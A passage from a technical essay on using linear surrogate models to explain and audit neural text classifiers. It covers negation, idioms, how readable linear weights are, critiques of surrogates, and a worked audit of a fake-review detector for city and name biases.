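*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) gives less clear evidence for specialised negation components. Across 12,000 matched sentence pairs, the strongest effects were in a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. By the paper's measure, disabling these heads weakened the model's response to negation on sentences from the paper's own templates but slightly strengthened it on an external benchmark. Disabling random heads did almost nothing, so the selected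 heads influence how GPT-2 responds to negators, though not always in the same direction.

All these experiments test how models complete sentences or answer questions. A sentiment classifier fine-tuned on reviews has learned from many labelled examples of "not good", and may handle negation much better. The results are therefore a reason to test each classifier, but they can't be used to estimate how well it will handle negation.

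### Similar embeddings with opposite meanings

Surrogates built on embeddings face a related problem, because adding "not" to a sentence may hardly change its embedding. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that sentences such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have embeddings with high cosine similarity, meaning that the vectors point in nearly the same direction. ProtoSurE's features are similarities to prototype sentences, so a complaint that breakfast was "not good" might be almost as similar to a favourable prototype as praise would be.

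Encoders differ widely in how well they distinguish negation from a slight alteration. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared each sentence with a negated version and with a slightly altered one, then measured the overlap between the two similarity distributions. The overlap was 0.02 for one encoder and 0.98 in the worst case shown. Fine-tuning can also help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports significantly better results on negation benchmarks after training an encoder on synthetic examples.

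Tests of this kind can go wrong because changes in wording and meaning tend to be correlated. Negating a sentence usually adds one word, whereas restating it replaces most of them. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found that natural reversals shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary with the original instruction, while faithful restatements shared only 6%. A similarity score that mostly tracks wording will therefore rank the reversals as closer in meaning than the restatements. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that shared wording distorts embedding similarity.

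Frias separated the two influences by varying them independently. For "The soup was good", such a design would use four comparison sentences:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same opinion | "The soup was really good" | "I'd happily eat that broth again" |
| Opposite opinion | "The soup was not good" | "I left most of my bowl untouched" |

A naive test compares "The soup was not good" with "I'd happily eat that broth again". In Frias's experiments, encoders tested this way had an AUC of exactly 0 for telling the same decision from the opposite one in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task. When Frias compared sentences with similar amounts of shared wording, the same encoders had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.815. Each cell had only ten pairs per task, so individual figures are imprecise, but the difference between the two designs is too large to be noise.

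A linear surrogate can detect a negator even when the vectors for the texts with and without it have a very high cosine similarity. In Frias's example, replacing "withhold" with "administer" in a medical instruction left a similarity of 0.96. If both vectors have length 1, they are still 0.28 apart, and a linear model can put a large weight on the direction in which they differ. Whether it does depends on the query texts and on how well the same direction works for other sentences.

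### A paired test for a surrogate

The most direct way to find out how much fidelity a surrogate loses on negation is to give the classifier and the surrogate the same affirmative and negated sentences:

1. Choose sentences without a negator from the kind of text the surrogate is meant for, half of them with a positive opinion and half with a negative one.
2. Negate the main predicate of each sentence and change nothing else. Make further versions with other negators.
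3. Have someone check that every negated sentence is grammatical and unambiguous.
4. Record both models' logits before and after, and compare the changes.

Sentences with "is" or "was" work best for isolating the effect of negation, because negating "The acting is good" adds only one word. Negating "I liked it" also changes "liked" to "like", which may have a different weight in the surrogate. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses single-clause sentences to isolate this effect, then tests whether its results hold for natural sentences whose main clause can be meaningfully negated.

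Results also depend on which negators are tested. In *XPROAX* (2021), a paper on local explanations, a random forest classified "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive but seemed able to handle "not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy changed dramatically when the same negation was written as a prefix rather than as "not". A bag-of-words surrogate has no difficulty with prefixes, because it gives "unpleasant" its own weight. Results for prefixes therefore belong in a separate row, so that they don't hide failures on phrases like "not pleasant".

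Skipping the check in step 3 can ruin the test. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, used templates to insert negators into about 200 sentences and found that DistilBERT changed its decision on only 28.5% of them. One of the altered sentences began "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable", which has no clear meaning to reverse. The paper lists this sentence as a failure even though DistilBERT changed its decision, which was supposed to count as a success. The 28.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how DistilBERT handles well-formed negation.

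A bag-of-words surrogate predicts the same change, the weight of "not", for every pair of texts that differs only in that word. If that weight isn't zero, the surrogate's score moves in the right direction for exactly half of a balanced set of pairs. A classifier that handles negation should come close to 100%, as Zhou and colleagues' models did. The surrogate's typical error in predicting the classifier's changes can't fall below the standard deviation of those changes, so the analyst can calculate the best possible result before fitting the surrogate.

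Suppose a test has 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, and the classifier behaves like the first one in the opening table. Adding "not" changes its logit by an average of −5.0 for positive sentences and +3.5 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the surrogate's weight for "not" is −0.4, the results are:

| Prediction for the effect of "not" | Typical error in the change |
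| --- | --- |
| No change | 4.43 |
| The surrogate's weight, −0.4 | 4.38 |
| The best possible constant, −0.75 | 4.37 |

Adjusting the weight hardly helps this surrogate, but the same pairs can show how much negated phrases or fading modifiers would improve its predictions.

Two controls make the results easier to interpret. The first inserts a word that shouldn't reverse the opinion, as in "The acting is also good", and shows how much the logits change when any word is inserted. The second adds a negator that doesn't change the opinion, as in "The acting is good, and I had not read the book". A surrogate with a large negative weight for "not" will lower its score here, while a good classifier's score will hardly change. Splitting the results by the classifier's original logit also helps, because a negator that would reverse an uncertain prediction may not reverse a confident one. When several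 versions come from one sentence or template, a bootstrap should resample whole sentences or templates, keeping all versions of each together.

The paired test measures how the models respond to negation, but not how often negation matters in real texts. To estimate that, the analyst also needs the surrogate's fidelity on natural texts that contain negators.

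## Idioms and figurative language

*A Survey of Idiom Datasets for Psycholinguistic and Computational Research* (Flor, Liu and Feldman, 2025) defines idioms as conventional expressions whose meanings can't be reliably inferred from their individual words. "Not my cup of tea" is a complaint, but "cup" and "tea" are neutral words, and knowing what they mean doesn't help a reader guess that the speaker disliked a film. A classifier therefore has to learn idioms phrase by phrase. By contrast, "not" has much the same effect on "good", "funny" and thousands of other words, so a model that learns the rule can apply it to phrases it has never seen. Some idioms are less opaque than others. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to secrets, whereas "kick the bucket" can't be divided this way.

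### Scoring "not my cup of tea" word by word

Suppose a surrogate has an intercept of 0.2 and weights of −0.4 for "not", 0.2 for "film", 0.1 for "my" and zero for all other words, including "cup" and "tea". It gives "This film was not my cup of tea" a logit of 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1, which is just positive. A classifier that has learned the idiom might give it −2.6. The simplest model with fading modifiers doesn't help, because it multiplies the weight of "tea", which is zero. A separate weight for "tea" after a negator could capture the idiom's negative meaning, but it would also lower the score of "We did not order tea".

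A linear surrogate fitted by least squares would assign part of the negative effect of "not my cup of tea" to the word "tea". Suppose "tea" occurs in 100 query texts. In 20 of them it is part of the idiom, and the classifier's logit is 3 lower than the surrogate's other weights predict. In the other 80 it refers to the drink and has no effect on the logit. If the other weights stay fixed, "tea" gets a weight of −0.6. The surrogate then underestimates the idiom's effect by 2.4 and wrongly lowers the scores of the other 80 texts by 0.6.

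A feature for the phrase "cup of tea" solves both problems if the idiom is frequent enough in the query texts. Most idioms are not. Jochim, Bonin and colleagues (2018), in *SLIDE*, took 8,637 idioms from Wiktionary, counted them in about 200 million news articles and other publications, and kept the 5,000 most frequent for a sentiment lexicon. At the same rates, query texts would contain them this often:

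| Idiom's frequency rank | Documents in the corpus | Expected in 5,000 query texts | Expected in 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500th | 160,900 | 4 | 805 |
| 2,500th | 11,430 | 0.3 | 57 |
| 5,000th | 1,266 | 0.03 | 6 |

Reviews may well contain more idioms than news does, but even at ten times these rates, the 2,500th idiom would appear only about three times in 5,000 texts. Each exact phrase is rarer still because idioms vary in form. For "on one's feet", Jochim and colleagues added up the counts for six possessives, from "my" to "their", and a surrogate would also need to merge such forms.

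As with negated phrases, the analyst can write extra query texts. Twenty for each idiom in SLIDE would take 100,000 classifier queries, which is feasible. An option that needs fewer queries is to use the lexicon to define just two features, the number of positive idioms in a text and the number of negative ones. Each feature's weight would be an average over its idioms, so it would not show whether the classifier treats any one of them differently from the rest.

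### Pleasant words and pleasant idioms

At least ten people voted on the sentiment of each idiom in the SLIDE lexicon, which labels 946 idioms positive, 1,108 negative, 2,945 neutral and one inappropriate. In *Confirming the Non-compositionality of Idioms for Sentiment Analysis*, Hwang and Hidey (2019) compared these votes with scores computed from the idioms' words. They added up each word's pleasantness rating from a dictionary, reversing the ratings after a negator, and divided the total by the idiom's length. The rank correlation between the word scores and the votes was −0.144 for positive idioms, 0.012 for neutral ones and 0.007 for negative ones, and Hwang and Hidey conclude that there is no discernible relation.

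The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because calculating them within each group leaves out the most important comparison, which is whether positive idioms contain more pleasant words than negative idioms. The vote measure also doesn't distinguish negative from neutral, so it can't vary much within those two groups.

Positive idioms had a lower mean word score (−329) than negative idioms (−275), when it should have been higher. For example, "two thumbs up" scored −377 and "fifth wheel" scored −293. These averages need some caution, because the paper reports a mean of −58 and a standard deviation of 18 for neutral idioms, yet both of its neutral examples score below −250.

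A surrogate also differs from a dictionary in that its weights are fitted. If "thumbs" mostly occurs in "two thumbs up", the word can get a positive weight and the surrogate will score the idiom correctly. So the study shows that the ordinary sentiment of words is a poor guide to the sentiment of idioms, but it doesn't measure how much fidelity a fitted surrogate would lose. Since 59% of the idioms are neutral, a common error may be to assign sentiment to a neutral idiom, as when the weight of "well" raises the score of "as well as".

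### Phrases that differ from their controls

Dankers and Lucas (2023), in *Non-Compositionality in Sentiment*, used people's judgements instead of a dictionary to work out what sentiment a phrase should have. They took 259 two-part phrases from film reviews and made six controls for each, three for each part, by replacing that part with others of the same grammatical type and similar sentiment. Three people rated each phrase and control on a 7-point scale from 0 to 6. Each phrase has two deviations, one for each part, calculated as the phrase's rating minus the average rating of the three controls that replace that part. Dankers and Lucas used the larger deviation.

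Ordinary negation would pass this test, even though a weighted sum can't represent it, because replacing "a good film" after "not" with an equally positive phrase should hardly change the rating. A large change in the rating therefore points to an effect that no general rule about the sentiment of the parts would predict.

The deviation was more than 1 point for 67 of the 259 phrases, and figurative language was over-represented among them. Three of the largest deviations show how differently a neural classifier, RoBERTa-large, handles such phrases:

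| Phrase | People's rating | Average of controls | RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "all the excitement of eating oatmeal" | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.33 |
| "a pressure cooker of horrified awe" | 1.00 | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| "a nearly terminal case of the cutes" | 5.33 | 1.22 | 2.00 |

RoBERTa-large recognised the joke about oatmeal, but its ratings of the other two phrases were close to those of the controls. Its F1 was 0.47 on all 259 phrases and 0.37 on the 67. The other seven models that Dankers and Lucas tested also did worse on the 67, by 0.04 to 0.16. Noise in the ratings probably explains part of this drop. Each phrase had only three raters, and an unusual set of ratings makes a phrase more likely to be among the 67 and also makes the classifier's prediction for it look wrong.

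Many of these phrases are a reviewer's own inventions rather than idioms. No lexicon will list "a nearly terminal case of the cutes", for example, and a phrase feature for it would probably never match another review.

### When the classifier misreads the idiom too

A surrogate that gives "terminal" a negative weight would probably agree with RoBERTa-large about the cutes, and both would be wrong. Fidelity on idioms can therefore be high because the classifier is bad at them. Suppose 100 test texts contain idioms, and in 40 of them the words point to the wrong sentiment. Two classifiers could give these results with a surrogate that simply follows the words:

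| Classifier | Classifier's accuracy | Surrogate's agreement with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows every idiom | 100% | 60% |
| Follows the words | 60% | 100% |

The surrogate explains the second classifier well because its weights correctly show why the classifier fails, which an auditor would want to know. But a reader who sees only the 100% fidelity might think the classifier handles idioms correctly, so fidelity on idioms has to be reported next to the classifier's accuracy on the same texts.

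Classifiers misread idioms. Among the difficult sentences that Barnes and colleagues collected, more contained idioms (132) than negation. *DualCoTs* (Niu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) asked language models directly for the sentiment of English idioms. Llama 2-70B classified 60.5% of them correctly, and ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, classified 66.0% correctly. Most of the labels came from SLIDE, so always answering "neutral" might have done almost as well. Both models are old, and current ones may know far more idioms.

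### One direction for figurative use

Neural networks can learn idioms because they combine words before computing the output. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traced this in a small Llama model with 245 idioms that also make sense literally. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and compared the probability of figurative continuations, such as "old", with that of literal ones, such as "angry". When they replaced the second attention layer's output at the idiom's words with an average value, the probability of the figurative continuations fell by 0.30 and that of the literal ones rose by 0.16. The same intervention after the first few layers had little effect, so the model evidently retrieves the idiom's meaning mostly in those early layers.

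Later layers can give a linear model features that already reflect the context. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, found a single direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that separates figurative from literal uses of nouns. They derived it without labels for figurative language, using human ratings of how concrete nouns are ("apple" is concrete, "justice" is abstract). At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for sentences about abstract nouns from those for sentences about concrete nouns, then combined the differences into one direction.

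A noun's position along this direction is a single number, a weighted sum of its activations. On two idiom datasets, MAGPIE and EPIE, this number separated idiomatic from literal uses with AUCs of 0.952 and 0.953. Classifiers trained on all 4,096 activations reached 0.985 and 0.992.

The idiomatic and literal examples contained different phrases, though, so some of this success may come from differences in their nouns. Scoring each noun by its human concreteness rating alone would show how much. A fairer test used 500 pairs of sentences with the same noun, such as a broken window and a window into a company's plans. The AUC was still about 0.90, while a score based only on the noun would get 0.5. On one dataset of metonymy, as in "The church joined the movement", the AUC was only 0.602, so the direction does not detect figurative language in general.

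Ghosh and Jiang's direction works like a linear probe, not a surrogate. It shows that a linear map can succeed when applied after the network's nonlinear processing. An analyst could add a phrase's score along this direction to a surrogate as a feature, but the score would indicate only that the phrase is figurative, not whether it is praise or criticism. The surrogate would still need a separate weight for each idiom's figurative use.

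### Testing the same phrase in both senses

A feature for a phrase also fails when the phrase has a literal use. "In the hole" is negative in SLIDE because it can mean being in debt, but for a golfer it is good news. One can test this by putting the idiom and a control phrase into two contexts, one for each sense. A classifier might give these (invented) logits:

| Context | "in the hole" | "in the park" | Effect of the idiom |
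| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The studio is …" | −2.0 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| "The golf ball is …" | 0.6 | 0.0 | +0.6 |

Any weighted sum of words and phrases within the idiom must predict the same effect in both rows. The best prediction is −0.8, which leaves an error of 0.7 on each of the four sentences. The arithmetic is the same as for "not good" and "not bad", with the context in place of the negator. Only a feature that combines the phrase with its context, such as "studio" together with "in the hole", would remove the error.

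The control phrase is important because the context often reveals whether a phrase is meant idiomatically. In *IdiomX*, Sharara and Abi Akl (2026) trained models to distinguish idiomatic from literal sentences in a balanced dataset written largely by a language model. A linear model trained on the labels with TF-IDF features was 86.5% accurate, and RoBERTa was 92.6% accurate. Context words like "illness" evidently reveal a good deal about the meaning of "kicked the bucket". Comparing the idiom with a control phrase in the same context cancels the weight that a sentiment surrogate gives to "illness".

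*DICE* is a dataset of 402 idioms, each with the same form and the same number of sentences in its literal and figurative senses. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, built it because literal examples in MAGPIE often change the form of the phrase, as in "kicked the tin bucket", which lets a model recognise them without using the context. DICE is a useful source of phrases because 299 of its idioms also appear in SLIDE and so have sentiment votes, although people would still need to label the sentiment of each sentence. Its sentences are less suitable for testing surrogates because a model could partly tell the two senses apart by length. The literal sentences, written by GPT-4, average 15.4 words, while the figurative ones, taken from existing collections, average 28.1.

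Mi and colleagues also propose a strict score, which counts an idiom as correct only if the model identifies its sense in every sentence. A model that calls everything figurative gets 50% accuracy but a strict score of zero. Llama 3.1 405B had an accuracy of 88% and a strict score of 60%. With about five sentences per idiom, independent errors at the same rate would give a strict score of roughly 53%, so the drop does not indicate a special weakness. The equivalent score for surrogates is the share of idioms for which the surrogate matches the classifier's decision in every sentence, reported next to the share for which the classifier matches the human sentiment labels.

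The test is harder than ordinary text because it gives both senses equal weight. In the MAGPIE sentences that *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) analysed, 34,138 uses were idiomatic and 10,313 were literal, so a phrase feature with the idiomatic value would suit about three-quarters of them. Individual phrases can differ greatly from this proportion. When Jochim and colleagues checked 300 of the most frequent positive and negative idioms in real contexts, 103, including "make it" and "play games", carried no sentiment in most contexts.

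## What a reader learns from the weights, and how they can mislead

People call a linear surrogate interpretable for at least four reasons. They can see every weight, work out the surrogate's output by hand, find a cue that the classifier shouldn't use, or foresee what an edit to a text will do. These abilities don't come together, and adding weights makes some of them easier and others harder:

| What the reader wants to do | With ten weights | With fifty thousand weights |
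| --- | --- | --- |
| See every weight | Yes, at a glance | Only by sorting or searching |
| Work out the surrogate's logit by hand | Yes | Yes for a short text, after looking up its words |
| Find a cue the classifier shouldn't use | Only if it is one of the ten features | Often, if the cue is a common word |
| Foresee the effect of an edit | Only for edits that change the ten features | For most changes of common words |

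A reader can see the weights and add them up using the surrogate alone, but using them to find a cue the classifier relies on, or to predict how an edit will change its output, also requires the surrogate to match the classifier closely. A surrogate with only ten word weights predicts that almost every edit has no effect, so it is easy to follow but of little use to an auditor.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. By this standard, linear models are not automatically interpretable, and one with enough features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also distinguishes a model's size from the work needed for one prediction. Even with a large bag-of-words surrogate, a person can score a review of 80 different words by hand, though doing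 so is tedious. But even ten weights may be too many to consider together, since Rudin puts the limit at seven items, give or take two.

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive meaning of its own. Linear models are less decomposable than they seem, because the meaning of each weight depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. The weight of "not" can change in the same way when an analyst adds "not good" as a feature.

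### Working out a probability from two weights

Even very small models can be hard to use if the reader wants a probability. For example, a word with a weight of 1.61 multiplies the odds of the positive class by five. Adding it to a review raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.36, an increase of 0.26, but raises a probability of 0.25 to 0.63, an increase of 0.38. To find the word's effect, the reader has to convert the starting probability to odds, apply the weight, and convert back.

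In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (IJCAI 2024), Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues tested whether skilled people can do this. They invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase, and analysed the answers of the 36 who completed the training examples and enough of the questions. Each of six scenarios showed a logistic model's weights for two numerical features, along with an input and the model's output, and then changed one feature. Participants had to say whether the output would rise or fall, and whether it would change by 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They could also answer "don't know". For the size of the change in the logistic model's output, "don't know" was the most common answer, followed by wrong answers and then correct ones.

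The same scenarios included a second model, which is the remedy that Dervovic and colleagues propose. It replaces the logistic function with three straight pieces:

probability = ½ + z/5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

Of all functions with three straight pieces, this one approximates the logistic function with the smallest squared error. It needs no retraining, and dividing a weight by 5.2 gives the change in probability. The word with a weight of 1.61 now adds 0.31 to the probability for any review, unless the result reaches the cut-off. Participants using this version were 23 to 50 percentage points more likely to get the size of the change right (95% confidence interval). They were only 3 to 16 points more likely to get the direction right, because the sign of a weight gives the direction in both models.

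The study probably exaggerates the difficulty. Participants didn't know what kind of model the weights belonged to, so they had to infer the logistic formula from a few examples. Someone who knows the formula and has a calculator can get every answer right. The result applies to people who receive a table of weights with no instructions, as many people do. The models were also standalone classifiers rather than surrogates.

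On public credit and bankruptcy datasets, the straight-line version lowered AUC by at most 0.003. The loss in AUC could be larger for a surrogate of a text classifier. The formula gives exactly 0 or 1 whenever the logistic probability is below 0.07 or above 0.93, and neural classifiers are often more confident than that. Deleting "dull" from a review with a logit of 4 would then appear to change nothing. For surrogates, it is simpler to report effects in logits, where the weights add up exactly, and give the probability only for the whole text.

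Showing more weights can also make people worse at predicting a model's output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. For the apartments used in the main comparisons, its predictions were the same in every condition. People who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately, while those who saw eight did worse than people who saw none.

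Visible weights also made people less likely to correct a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see this weight stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. The difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that the numbers had distracted them. A reader with a screen full of word weights may overlook a strange review in the same way, although these experiments used house prices rather than text. Showing only the weights of the words in that review would give the reader less to take in.

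### Rebuilding BERT from fifteen rules or ten thousand

Binder, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Global reconstruction of language models with linguistic rules*, measured how much fidelity an explanation loses when it is made shorter. They fine-tuned BERT to mark individual words in restaurant and laptop reviews that name an aspect of the product, such as "fish", or express sentiment, such as "good". They then extracted if-then rules that reproduce BERT's markings. One rule marks an adjective as sentiment if its subject is a proper noun, as in "John is friendly". BERT also marked 89% of the words that this rule marks.

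The rules could refer to specific words or only to categories, such as "adjective" or "synonym of good". They could look at one word or at two related words. Fidelity here is the F1 score with BERT's markings as the labels, and the ranges cover two tasks on two datasets:

| What the rules refer to | Number of rules | Fidelity (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One word, described by a category | 15 to 35 | 53% to 66% |
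| One specific word | 700 to 1,169 | 75% to 78% |
| Up to two words, described by categories | 1,787 to 2,791 | 63% to 70% |
| Up to two words, including specific words | 5,491 to 9,770 | 78% to 82% |

Binder and colleagues suggest pairs of categories as the best compromise because those rules use fewer than 300 different categories. However, the plain word lists matched BERT better with less than half as many rules. Which is easier to understand depends on what one counts, and the study counted rules and categories but did not ask anyone to use them. Letting the rules combine specific words with their neighbours improved on the word lists by only 3 to 5 points and required seven to ten times as many rules.

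A bag-of-words surrogate offers something close to a word list, so these results suggest that most of the achievable fidelity may come from single words. But word lists suit this task well, because a word like "delicious" expresses sentiment in almost any sentence. Its effect on the verdict of a whole review depends much more on context.

### What people make of an odd weight

Readers who see a surprising weight tend to invent a reason for it. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, studied this with a logistic regression that separates genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The model was trained on true labels, so it is not a surrogate. The words that most reliably pointed to fake reviews included "Chicago", "luxury", "husband" and "definitely". Eight participants judged reviews with the predictive words highlighted. All eight found the highlights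 confusing, and they either ignored them or made up explanations that often contradicted those of other participants.

"Chicago" probably indicates a fake review because people who write fake reviews tend to give the hotel's full name, including the city. Qu, Guo and Wang had language models propose patterns of this kind. In an earlier experiment with 220 people, those who saw such patterns detected fake reviews better, without a classifier's help, than those who saw only the words. But the patterns describe the reviews, so they don't establish whether or why a particular classifier responds to "Chicago".

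Showing word frequencies and examples alongside the weights can prevent some misreadings. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024), Qu, Arguello and Wang tested 300 people on words from Amazon product reviews whose weights look wrong, such as "problems", which predicts a positive review, and "fit", which predicts a negative one. Participants could judge a word's direction correctly from how often it occurred in positive and negative reviews, but they needed examples, such as "no problems", to explain it. A surrogate's weights could be shown with the same information, using the classifier's decisions in place of the true labels.

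The most direct evidence that a global surrogate teaches people about a neural classifier comes from an experiment by Arora and colleagues, in which participants edited hotel reviews to make BERT less confident in its original decision. Participants who had seen the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT could do this effectively, while those shown popular local explanations did no better than those shown no explanation. BERT scored the edited reviews, so the weights could help only if they were informative about BERT. The surrogate didn't need to be perfect, because participants could change many words and needed only some of the changes to work.

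Research from 2026 has mostly studied other kinds of explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a language model's answer to a changed question before and after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question, but not when the change involved a condition they had left out. Persuasive explanations could also distract people. Word weights leave out conditions too, so they don't show that "funny" will have a different effect next to "horror".

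Some researchers now replace human participants with language models, which are cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that these models can often match a text classifier's outputs with no information about the classifier except its task and class names. They do this by predicting the correct label, which is usually also the classifier's output. A test of whether weights help a reader therefore needs a control group that doesn't see the weights, and enough texts that the classifier gets wrong.

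### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong" somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one could replace the original model. A surrogate that agrees with the classifier on 90% of texts is wrong about the other 10%. A reader who can't tell which texts those are can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the classifier either. Users also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using a model that is interpretable from the start.

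The argument about the missing tenth is weaker when the classifier is available for queries, because an analyst can run both models on the text in question and see whether they agree. The analyst still can't tell from this comparison whether they agree for the same reasons, which is Rudin's objection to ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS.

Rudin's alternative is worth trying before deploying a neural classifier. Her evidence that simple models are about as accurate as complex ones comes mostly from structured data with meaningful features, and the finding often doesn't hold for text. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, a linear model trained on the labels was almost ten points less accurate than BERT. But on the Chicago hotel reviews, the two were close. Qu, Guo and Wang's logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.88. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which used the same 1,600 reviews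 with a different split, reported 90.9% accuracy for BERT. For that task, it would be hard to justify using a neural classifier and a surrogate instead of the linear model alone.

But many people who need to understand a classifier didn't choose it and can't replace it. A journalist, a regulator or a hotel owner whose reviews keep disappearing may only be able to submit texts to it. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, consider explanations most important where transparency by design is infeasible, but warn that they can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. Rudin would call a surrogate a summary of predictions, not an explanation. A summary is enough for an auditor, who uses it to decide which queries to run next, but not for someone who wants to know why the site rejected a particular review.

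### A faithful surrogate can hide what matters

Lakkaraju and Bastani show how badly a high-fidelity summary can mislead people who go no further. They asked 47 law students which features a bail classifier should and shouldn't use. Race and gender were the clear choices for exclusion, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates were the most wanted. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two. They also built three sets of rules that imitated it, and asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it. Each student saw only one version:

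| What the student saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but the differences are very large. The students had also read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal. A linear surrogate could hide a classifier's use of a person's origin in the same way, by leaving the relevant words out of its vocabulary.

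Further queries can expose this, but measuring fidelity can't. Changing only the race in a defendant's record would have revealed the bail classifier's rule directly. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with six other students, who could ask for separate descriptions of how the classifier treated different groups, and only one of them trusted it. To check for features that no single word identifies, such as a dialect, the analyst can also compare the classifier's scores and the surrogate's fidelity on texts by different groups of writers. In a simulation by Balagopalan and colleagues, larger differences in fidelity between groups led to larger differences in how accurately people made decisions about them.

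These tests cover only features that someone thinks to test. If a feature is absent from the surrogate, that is only weak evidence that the classifier ignores it, even when nobody intends to deceive. Binder and colleagues, for example, found no rules about gender or origin in their reconstruction of BERT. But they kept only rules that applied at least ten times in the training data and improved the overall F1, so a bias affecting a few sentences would probably not have appeared. If the classifier's owner supplies the surrogate, auditors should also fit their own.

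### Auditing a detector of fake reviews

Suppose a booking site for Chicago hotels uses a neural classifier to remove fake reviews. An auditor can submit texts and see the logits, where positive means "fake". The numbers in this example are invented, but the suspicious words come from Qu, Guo and Wang's list.

The auditor runs 20,000 reviews through the classifier and fits a bag-of-words surrogate to the logits by least squares. On held-out reviews, the surrogate's label matches the classifier's 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a constant prediction, and R² is 0.70. That is good enough to look for words the classifier may be wrong to rely on. The largest positive weights include 1.1 for "Chicago", 0.9 for "luxury" and 0.8 for "husband". "Luxury" might be a reasonable sign of advertising, but honest guests also name the city and mention their husbands.

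The auditor now edits real reviews and submits both the original and edited versions. Each test uses 200 reviews, enough to measure the average change to within about 0.1. The auditor also tests reviewers' names, even though they have no large weights, because a site shouldn't treat guests differently because of their names.

| Edit | Change predicted by the surrogate | Classifier's average change |
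| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete "Chicago" from the hotel's name | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| Add "Chicago" to the hotel's name | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Add "downtown" in the same place | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Replace "Chicago" with "Boston" | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Replace "my husband" with "my brother" | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Sign the review "Fatima" instead of "Emily" | 0.0 | +0.5 |

The tests confirm the suspicion about "Chicago". Deleting the word and adding it have opposite effects of nearly the same size, and the result for "downtown" shows that not every added word has this effect. "Boston" has almost the same effect as "Chicago", so the classifier seems to respond to a city in the hotel's name. The surrogate couldn't have revealed this, because "Boston" rarely appears in reviews of Chicago hotels.

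The weight of "husband" is misleading. The word probably occurs together with other signs of an invented story, and its weight in the surrogate includes their effect. An auditor who had published the table of weights would have accused the site of penalising married women.

The result for the names is the most serious, but it did not show in the weights, because each name occurs in only a few of the 20,000 reviews and the penalty on large weights keeps the weights of such rare words close to zero. One pair of names is weak evidence of bias, since the classifier may react to something peculiar to "Fatima" or "Emily". The auditor should repeat the test with dozens of names from each group before reporting a bias.

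For the city, the auditor can report that adding "Chicago" to a hotel's name raised the average logit by 1.2 and, say, changed the decision from genuine to fake for 24 of the 200 reviews. This result describes the classifier itself, so it remains true however poor the surrogate is. Whether the site should stop using the cue is a separate question. In the research data, the city's name is more common in fake reviews, but crowd workers wrote those reviews about stays they had only imagined. It isn't suspicious for a guest to write "Hilton Chicago" when that is the hotel's name.
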